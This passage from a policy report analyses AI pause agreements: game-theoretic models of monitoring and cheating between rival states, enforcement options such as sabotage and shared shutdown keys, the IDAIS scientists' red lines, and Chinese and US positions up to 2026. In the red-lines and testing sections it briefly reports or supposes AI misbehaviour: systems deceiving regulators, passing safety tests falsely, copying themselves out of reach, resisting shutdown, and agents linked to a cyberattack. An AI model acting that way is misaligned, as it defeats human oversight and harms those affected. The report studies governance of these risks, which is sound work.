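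| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart development | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research extends the agreement because it makes the pause safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a mutual pause by about a third. He starts from a risk of 10 per cent, so the cut raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less attractive, and both countries are willing to spend more on monitoring.

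Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to the end of the period the model covers. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the pause is due to end. Cheaper monitoring would also make an agreement possible with a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind.

Gan warns that his inputs are only a scenario and that he knows of no evidence that could fix the values of survival and control. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader would give the follower a decisive advantage, even if only for a while. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start and meets no response overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, overtaking the leader during the pause would not be decisive.

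The dates are therefore not forecasts, but the mechanism behind them is more robust. Any pause that lets countries accumulate chips also lets a later cheater move faster. A limit on new chips would slow this down, as would a detection standard that tightened over time, which Gan recommends for longer agreements. Requiring inspectors to find a violation within a year might be enough at first, but a year into the pause, a follower could catch up in less than nine months.

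### If survival matters more than control

The governments in Gan's model value control four times as much as survival, so they hardly resemble a state whose main fear is catastrophe. The table below uses his formulas to show what happens as the value of survival rises, with control still worth 4 and everything else unchanged.

| Value of survival | Both pause | Cheat and get no answer | Both race | Wait while the rival advances |
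|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

A little more fear makes the agreement easier to sustain. If survival is worth 2, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, down from 32 per cent. The pause is also worth more compared with a race, so governments will pay for more monitoring. They can keep the agreement going until the response window shrinks to 4.3 months.

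With survival worth 5, the agreement breaks down. Cheating is still worth slightly more than complying, 6.4 against 6.1. But a government that discovers the cheating would now rather wait than race, because a race would double the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent. The cheater knows this, so the threat to resume development no longer deters it, even if inspections are perfect.

Once survival is worth 3, governments are too frightened to respond to a violation, but until it is worth 8, they are not frightened enough to avoid committing one. Above 8, neither government wants to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep.

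Gan finds the same difficulty when he uses the risks from his own simulation, which are higher than those in his game. A race started at the beginning of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a completed pause. The leader would not restart the race at those odds, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating at first. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat of restarting credible. Cooperation then ends at month 10.4 because the response window has shrunk. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that governments stop paying for the monitoring almost at once.

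Unequal fear is even worse. Suppose one government values survival at 10 and its rival values it at 1. The frightened government will comply, and it won't race even if it discovers that its rival is cheating. The rival can therefore raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by cheating, without setting off a race. To deter the rival, the frightened government needs a response it would be willing to carry out.

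### Responding to a discovered violation

Cold War governments had several such responses. The Congressional Research Service describes a sequence that starts with raising the matter privately, moves on to changing one's own forces to offset the violation, and ends with leaving the treaty. Milburn and Watman also suggested demanding that the other side correct the violation or show that there had been a mistake. They thought the United States could make this demand on suspicion alone, and that the Soviet reply would be useful evidence.

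Talks settled many small disputes under the INF Treaty. For example, the Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in ways the treaty did not allow, and they changed the practice after discussions in a joint commission. Talks might work even better for accidental AI violations if both governments feared losing control, because each would want to know if its own laboratory had unknowingly crossed a limit.

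Deliberate violations would need stronger responses, and these affect the danger in different ways.

| Response | Effect on the danger of losing control | Would a fearful government carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Increases it | Less likely as its fear grows |
| Impose sanctions | Little direct effect | Probably, but they may work too slowly |
| Sabotage or attack the project | May remove it, at the risk of war | More likely as its fear grows |
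| Shut down chips under joint control | Reduces it, unless the cheater uses hidden chips | Probably, because it costs little |

A government that mainly fears its rival benefits from resuming development, because this restores some of the lost balance. A government that fears uncontrollable AI would be adding a second dangerous project to its rival's. It might resume anyway if it trusted its own engineers much more than its rival's, but its threat to do so would be weaker than that of a government that cared mostly about winning.

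Sanctions avoid this problem. If survival is worth 5 in Gan's game, a cheater gains only 0.3 over complying. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, a penalty worth 0.75 would cancel that gain. If survival is worth 1, the cheater gains 0.7, and the penalty would have to be worth 1.75. Shared fear can therefore make mild sanctions effective where a threat to race no longer works.

The calculation assumes that sanctions would still hurt after the cheater had succeeded, which is doubtful. Finke expects great powers to face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement, and thinks fear of damaging their reputation would be their main reason to comply. But reputation matters mostly to a state that still needs to trade with others, and Finke isn't sure a state with very advanced AI would. Sanctions also take time, and a cheater close to a dangerous system might need only weeks to finish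 it.

Sabotage could be much faster. Fear also makes the threat of sabotage more credible, since a government that believes a project threatens everyone may take large risks to stop it. However, Barnett and Scher doubt that such threats would keep the peace for long. For them to work, each state has to be able to see what its rivals are building and interfere with it. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

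Sabotage can also escalate. Katzke and Futerman consider attacks on data centres with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons. They point out that having a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because the attacker could hope the other side would not respond with full force. An attack would also have to come before anyone could be sure what the project would produce.

False alarms make a violent response especially dangerous when cheating is rare. Suppose a state has a 1 per cent chance of cheating, inspectors would catch it 40 per cent of the time, and they would wrongly accuse an honest state 2 per cent of the time. Only about one accusation in six would be correct. If the state had a 30 per cent chance of cheating and inspectors caught 80 per cent of violations, with the same rate of false accusations, about 94 per cent of accusations would be correct. In the first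 case, most accusations would be wrong because shared fear had made cheating so rare. Milburn and Watman's low standard of evidence is enough to justify asking questions but not bombing a data centre.

Joint enforcement comes closest to what a government afraid of losing control of AI would want. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. Barnett and Scher call for a similar ability to stop dangerous AI work on demand, an "Off Switch". A government could withhold its key without building anything dangerous or using force. If the cheater withheld its own keys in return, both sides would stop, and a government that feared catastrophe could accept that much more easily than a race.

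No such system exists yet, and Finke assumes for his own proposal that states won't have one. A cheater could use hidden chips that nobody else held keys to. States might also withhold keys for other reasons, such as a trade dispute, and a government whose economy depended on AI would hesitate to give a rival that power. A shutdown would also come too late if an AI system had already copied itself to computers outside the scheme.

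Any punishment can also discourage governments from reporting their own violations, a drawback that matters little for missiles. A government that discovers a dangerous system in its own country may need foreign help to contain it, but it has a reason to keep quiet if reporting the system would bring sanctions or an attack. An agreement against loss of control would therefore have to treat a prompt confession more leniently than a violation that inspectors uncover.

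### When beliefs differ or change

An agreement that relies on fear becomes weaker if the fear fades. Suppose inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, which was enough when the other state had a 1 per cent chance of cheating. A new leader there takes the danger less seriously, and the chance of cheating rises to 10 per cent. If an undetected violation does 100 units of harm, the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 6, and the inspectors couldn't immediately improve enough to bring it back down. A government that accepts weak inspections because its partner is frightened is therefore also relying on the partner's future leaders to stay frightened.

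Gan's model shows a similar effect. If both governments came to believe AI posed no risk of catastrophe, the detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to 70 per cent. The gain from cooperating, which limits what they would pay for monitoring, would fall from 1.5 to 0.6. Ending the agreement would do little harm if they were right, but it would be dangerous if they were wrong or if only one of them had changed its mind.

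Finke studies how an agreement between China and NATO members to cap training compute might be relaxed or ended. He thinks strong fear can make states accept unusual intrusions. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states later accepted unprecedented international nuclear inspections. Finke assumes that governments signing an AI agreement would feel a comparable fear, but he doesn't assume that it would last. He expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in most other areas of policy.

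A successful agreement might reduce the fear, because after several quiet years leaders could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Finke considers a lack of incidents only weak evidence that relaxing the limits would be safe, because systems built under the limits show little about the stronger ones that would follow. Companies that want to build those stronger systems would also have good reason to present the quiet years as proof of safety, while opponents could stage incidents to keep the limits in place.

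Governments could also disagree about which danger the agreement was meant to prevent. One might be ready to relax the limits once engineers had learned to control AI, while another still worried about mass unemployment or engineered pandemics. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limits, but governments might be more or less cautious than the council, and could see its power as a threat to their sovereignty.

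He recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address uncontrollable AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since all parties would have to agree, neither the least worried government nor the most worried one could set the conditions alone. An extension would also need every party's consent, so a single government that was no longer afraid might be able to end the agreement by refusing.

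A government could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. Finke chose that period so that signatories would be free to respond to a large data centre being built by a state that had not signed, before it was finished. A government afraid of losing control would instead need the notice period to change the departing state's mind, and would probably want longer than four months. START required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

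A change of leaders or circumstances can easily lead a state to leave a treaty, even without cheating by other parties. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined soon afterwards, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later. It also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse.

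Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state could build frontier AI, because states have used such clauses controversially. That would protect the agreement from a passing change of mood, but Finke also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A government that had lost its fear and could not legally leave might stay in and cheat. Its partners would then have to catch it with inspections designed for a state that still feared AI. If it could withdraw openly, its partners would at least have four months' warning.

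## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, and Beijing's response

Some of the best-known AI scientists in China and the West say they fear uncontrollable AI. They have met five times since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and signed a joint statement each time. It is much harder to establish whether the Chinese government shares their fear.

Four scientists founded the series. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

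### The five statements

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

| Meeting | Signatories | Main danger | Checks between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Misuse and loss of control | None, though governments would cooperate on shutting systems down |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Misuse and loss of control | An international audit of each country's regulations |
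| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Misuse and loss of control | Research at first, and possibly checks on other states' claims later |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders and others | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Shared warnings about attacks |

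The five groups wanted checks because AI might escape control or help someone do great harm, and none asked for verification against a rival. Mostly, they wanted developers to prove to their own governments that their systems were safe, which gives a foreign government nothing to inspect.

The Oxford group set this pattern. Its statement appears in English and Chinese in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. The group wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross red lines. If a system did, its developer would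 have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

The Chinese version of the Oxford statement is firmer than the English one. In the English version, the scientists believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese version has "will". The English version also holds that developers "should" convince regulators, while in the Chinese version they "must" do so and need the regulators' approval. The Chinese signatories evidently did not ask for a softer text to show at home.

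### The Beijing red lines

The second group proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories did not explain how an outsider would check each line, so the last column below uses the methods described by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
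| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or build an equally capable successor, without explicit human approval and help | Large training runs, through chips and power use, but not whether a person approved them; copying leaves few traces |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Very little, partly because the signatories did not define "unduly" |
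| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | The answers of a public model; an unreleased one only with the developer's permission |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | An attack that has already happened; the ability beforehand only through tests |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | Almost nothing without close access, and perhaps not even then |

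Outsiders are most likely to detect violations of the two lines about weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone can question a public model about pathogens, and the victim of a cyberattack may notice it. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. But by then the harm had been done, and lawyers could still argue over whether it was serious enough to cross the line.

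Three of the five lines forbid an ability, even if the system never uses it. A system that could copy itself would violate them while idle on a server, and neither a satellite nor a power meter would show anything unusual. The line on deception is the biggest problem because a system that had crossed it might falsely pass the tests for the other four.

The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Mathematical proofs are still a distant prospect for systems like today's. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has a formal verification project, but it checks the code that AI agents write, which is much easier than proving how the agents themselves will behave.

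To enforce the lines, each government would register large training runs and regulate its own developers. An international audit would then judge whether its regulations met a global standard, and a country that failed would lose access to world markets. As worded, the proposal would have auditors examine a country's rules rather than its laboratories, so a country with strict laws and lax inspectors might pass. Whoever controlled the audit could also use it to keep a rival's products out, the kind of abuse Dong suspects behind American safety standards.

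The Beijing signatories included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The scientists then presented the agreed text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI. FAR.AI helped to organise the meeting and may have been inclined to report a good reception, and its account doesn't name the officials or mention any promise from them.

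### Checking what other states claim

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its Venice meeting, came closest to asking for verification between states. It urged governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Its 31 signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, Zhipu's chief scientist and Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman.

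The signatories proposed that governments first set early-warning levels of capability, below the red lines. A developer whose model reached one of these levels would have to present a safety case to its own government, and independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. Auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The signatories wanted safety cases because they thought testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

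Meanwhile, researchers would develop ways for outsiders to confirm that a developer's test results were true and its promised safeguards were in place. The same methods might eventually let one state check another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software logs and devices on AI chips. They wanted international teams to try to break each method so that all sides could trust it.

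This kind of verification is meant to guard against loss of control, but it could not be kept as separate from rivalry between states as the signatories hoped, because inspectors checking declarations of training runs would still have to learn how many chips a state had. The Venice group wanted verification methods that protect privacy, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The scientists in Shanghai treated the danger as present rather than future, declaring that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for "global verifiable red lines" on behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and for research on systems that are safe by design. They asked for more verification of behaviour than earlier groups had, although behaviour is the hardest thing for inspectors to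 verify.

Two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps write technical standards. Others included a founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Some people close to AI development and regulation therefore shared the fear, although an employee's signature does not commit an employer.

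### A different enemy in London

The London group met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice in Chinese and English, contains the full text of the group's statement. The scientists warned that attackers with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after.

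These attackers are criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, rather than a rival state or an AI system that nobody controls. The London statement therefore gives a third reason to cooperate, which each government can accept without much trust in the other. A footnote in the Chinese text defines non-state actors as people acting without a government's authorisation, which excludes the hackers whom Washington and Beijing employ against each other.

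The group's requests were more practical than before. The scientists wanted each leading country to be able to test the most advanced models itself. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted these levels fixed in a "legal compact" instead of left to voluntary promises. They thought delays were especially important for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They also wanted countries to share signs of attacks in progress and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

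None of this would let one state inspect another's development of AI. Loss of control appears once, in the last paragraph, which treats the trouble with cyberattacks as a warning about this and other risks. The scientists may still have worried about it, but they described cyberattacks as the more immediate danger and may also have expected governments to act on them sooner. The five dialogues therefore don't show a steadily growing demand for verification against loss of control, since the most recent one doesn't fit that pattern.

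The two official versions also differ on the size of the danger. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This is probably a translation error. It matters little in an appeal, but negotiators of a treaty with numerical limits would have to be more careful.

### Whose fear the statements record

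The signatories chose to attend meetings about catastrophic risk, so their agreement can't show what a typical Chinese or Western scientist believes. The five statements also aren't independent samples, because Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all of them. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that they signed the last. Nobody on the lists for the first four meetings gave OpenAI or Google as an employer, or DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which have built some of China's best-known models.

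The statements are better evidence that influential people in China hold the fear sincerely. Several have expressed it more strongly elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations, includes a warning by Yao that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, has compared how a superintelligence would see humans to how humans see ants.

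Many of the Chinese signatories work for state universities and institutes, and they have met twice in China and spoken to officials there. The government therefore seems at least to tolerate what they say. The signatures don't show whether it does so because it agrees with them, because it wants their advice, or because respected scientists who talk about shared dangers are useful in dealing with the West.

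*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that unofficial dialogues informed later official negotiations, and gives the Oxford and Beijing statements as examples. Even if the statements did influence diplomats, a government can borrow scientists' language for a communiqué without sharing their estimate of the risk.

### How far the fear reached the Chinese state

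Chinese officials warned about losing control of AI before the first dialogue. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", a grave threat that is obvious but ignored. MIRI quotes both. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) also calls for controllability, but lists it alongside safety, reliability and fairness.

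In February 2025, several leading institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a summit in France. (MIRI dates its founding to June.) The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of governance, all of whom have signed IDAIS statements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the association as a sign that concern about AI safety can spread between political systems, though it takes different forms in each.

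Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), on that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement, so it has a stake in finding progress, but it acknowledges that some of the announcements changed little. At the conference, an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support.

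CnAISDA also released an updated set of safety promises, which 22 companies had signed, up from 17. The companies promised to test their models and keep safety teams, among other things. The new version refers to preventing risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, and drops an earlier reference to AI agents. Concordia found the companies' descriptions of their practices too generic to show what any of them did.

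One speaker, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, had briefed the Politburo, the 24 most senior officials of the Communist Party, in April 2025. He warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could develop beyond what people could predict or control. He added that countries and companies that rushed to use AI might gain a temporary strategic advantage but weaken human oversight, and he put keeping control of AI ahead of gaining an advantage over rivals.

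Zheng's speech is good evidence that a scientist with access to China's leaders was worried, but weaker evidence that the leaders he advised were worried too. He had not spoken publicly about these dangers before July, and Concordia does not report whether he raised them with the Politburo three months earlier.

The same conference produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. It calls for risk assessments, emergency responses, shared information about threats, and testing platforms whose results countries would recognise from one another. These are among the least intrusive kinds of cooperation. MIRI attributes the plan to the Foreign Ministry. Concordia points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

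### Xi Jinping on loss of control

President Xi Jinping opened the next conference himself on 17 July 2026. In the published text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Hugging Face had announced its break-in only the day before, and OpenAI had not yet discovered its part in it, so the speech was very unlikely to be a response to it.

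In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. Chinese policymakers had long asked for "controllable" technology, but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese suppliers. The term Xi used this time is narrower, and Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that run amok. In January he had given a Politburo study session a similar warning about future technologies in general, which is harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners because he was addressing his own officials.

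Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders fear what the international safety community fears. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, treated preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI as part of human control. A government with that worry might strictly regulate chatbots and workplaces without limiting superintelligence.

Elsewhere in the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes, AI centres with six regional organisations and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he attached no number or deadline to preventing loss of control. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security and placing one country's security above that of others. MIRI quotes the sentence on human control but leaves out the one on national security. Ng and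 Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, treated the omitted sentence as a main point of the speech and as a rebuke to American limits on sharing technology.

Governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, at the same conference. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says the organisation will help developing countries catch up in AI and respect each member's sovereignty. It mentions no power to inspect anyone. The conference did ask the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently.

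Other governments also put development first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in UN consultations with over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group that gave top priority to helping countries build AI capacity, while most other groups chose safety. The gap between Chinese scientists and their government may therefore be partly the usual gap between experts and governments.

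### The Foreign Ministry's response in September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and cooperation with other countries, including China. He also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

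Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents this as a reply to the demand for restrictions on China, while NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* presents it as a rejection of the slowdown. Guo's words fit either reading because Amodei's essay had called for both the restrictions and a slowdown. The ministry also asked for "open and inclusive" development.

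The state-run newspaper *Global Times* more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI industry. Yet the minister of state security had recently urged the government to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. China's government was evidently willing to discuss AI's dangers in its own terms, but objected when an American raised them alongside export controls.

The response is poor evidence that Beijing doesn't fear losing control of AI, because a government that fears this could still refuse a plan that would slow everyone down and keep its country in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was also restricting China's access to compute. However, "fearmongering" is a strange word for a government to choose if it shares the fear, and Guo could have welcomed the slowdown and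 rejected only the chip controls.

### What the warnings are worth

Official warnings are easy to issue, and a government can have several reasons to issue them. It may want influence over international rules, or a good reputation in countries that might buy its AI. Above all, a country that trails in AI benefits if the leading country slows down.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing seriously fears uncontrollable AI. Suppose also that a fearful Chinese government would issue warnings like Xi's with 90 per cent probability and, for the reasons above, a fearless one would do so with 60 per cent probability. After hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate only to about 39 per cent. If China instead took a step that required a real sacrifice, which 40 per cent of fearful governments would take but only 5 per cent of fearless ones,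 the estimate should rise from 30 to about 77 per cent. If China took no such step, it should fall to about 21 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why steps that require sacrifice deserve more attention than speeches.

| Step | What China had done by September 2026 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Back a safety association | Done | Very little |
| Collect promises from companies | Done, with 22 companies by July 2025 | Little, since the promises are voluntary |
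| Test models for dangerous abilities | Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested 18 | Some effort, and possible embarrassment |
| Bind developers of the strongest models | Modest requirements | Speed |
| Hold back the weights of powerful models | No general policy | Influence and customers abroad |
| Offer to admit foreign inspectors | No offer in Xi's speech, the action plan or the chair's statement | Secrets |

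The tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory are the best sign that the scientists' ideas have been put into practice. Working with Concordia AI, the laboratory wrote a framework with its own red lines and earlier warning signs. Several resemble those from Beijing, including self-replication, deception and AI research that runs without human control. But developers give nothing up by adopting the framework, because they are free to ignore it.

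The fifth row is the strongest evidence against the idea that Beijing shares the scientists' fear. The Oxford signatories wanted developers to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, which is impossible once anyone can download its weights. Xi nevertheless reaffirmed China's support for open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China suggests that he sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. His support could still be consistent with the scientists' fear, because outsiders can examine an open model without asking permission, and Chinese leaders may believe that today's models are too weak to escape control. Arcesati mentions press reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models, but thinks the limits could be meant to protect know-how.

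Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, they have given it more prominence as Chinese models have approached the frontier. This is also some evidence against the suspicion that China wants only to slow the leader. If that were its only aim, its warnings should have faded as the gap closed, because a follower then gains less from the leader's restraint. Lu leaves open whether the change is a strategy or mere opportunism, because a country selling advanced AI to the world also needs to look responsible.

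Statements by China's leaders can also influence companies there. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America notes that companies study officials' careful language and may benefit from following it. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. If Chinese regulators begin to delay their own companies' best models while those companies are competing with American ones for the same customers, outsiders will have much better evidence than they have now that Beijing means what it says.

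Private conversations may reveal more than public statements. *Ahead of Beijing* describes six days that members of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control. They concluded that the United States and China have common cause. But they had gone looking for it, and people who agree to such meetings are as self-selected as those who sign the dialogues' statements.

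China may also be reluctant to make sacrifices because it fears uncontrollable AI but expects the United States to race anyway. In such a trust dilemma, a frightened government looks from outside just like one that isn't afraid. Beijing's restraint would then depend on whether it believed Washington was afraid too.

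## The American turn from safety in 2025 and the talks with China in 2026

In 2025 the United States gave Beijing little reason to believe it feared uncontrollable AI. Between February and September the Trump administration refused to sign an international statement on AI, removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute, published a strategy for winning the AI race, and rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations. In 2026 the administration opened talks with China about AI risks, and some of the safety language came back.

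### Paris and the renamed institute

Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

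Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes the four aims Vance set out. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs. The dangers he saw in AI came from other governments using it as they intended. In a passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, surveillance and propaganda.

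The refusal to sign the summit statement did not cancel any inspections, because such statements don't create them. Vance's main target was also Europe rather than China. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presents his speech as an attack on European rules.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

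| CAISI's task | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers | Misuse, and partly loss of control |
| Compare American and adversary systems, and follow the adoption of foreign AI | A rival's gain in power |
| Look for back doors and other covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems | A rival's deliberate use |
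| Resist foreign rules that burden American technology, and secure American dominance of AI standards | Lost markets and influence |

The testing continued as security work. The list of tasks doesn't name loss of control, but the first task still bears on it, because an AI system that can break into networks is harder to contain. The third task is more revealing, because a method for finding covert, malicious behaviour would work on American and Chinese models alike, whether a foreign spy had planted the behaviour or the model had acquired it in training. The department mentioned this search only in connection with adversaries.

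People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to promoting innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relays the opposite view, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Both can be right, because staff can keep running the same tests after the government changes what it wants the results for. If a test showed that an American model resisted shutdown, a government worried about losing control of AI would want to delay the model, while one worried about China might ask how long the delay would take.

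### What Washington wanted to verify

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, opens with President Trump's statement that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance is a relative gain, so two countries can't both have it. An equal limit on American and Chinese AI would serve that aim only if it preserved the American lead.

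The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan. Yet the plan recommends monitoring for unforeseen risks and has sections on evaluating models, on controlling them and on interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed these measures and the plan's attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It points out that the plan justifies interpretability research by its use in national security and defence. An army can't rely on AI in battle if it can't predict what the AI will do, so a government can fund research on control purely to beat its rivals.

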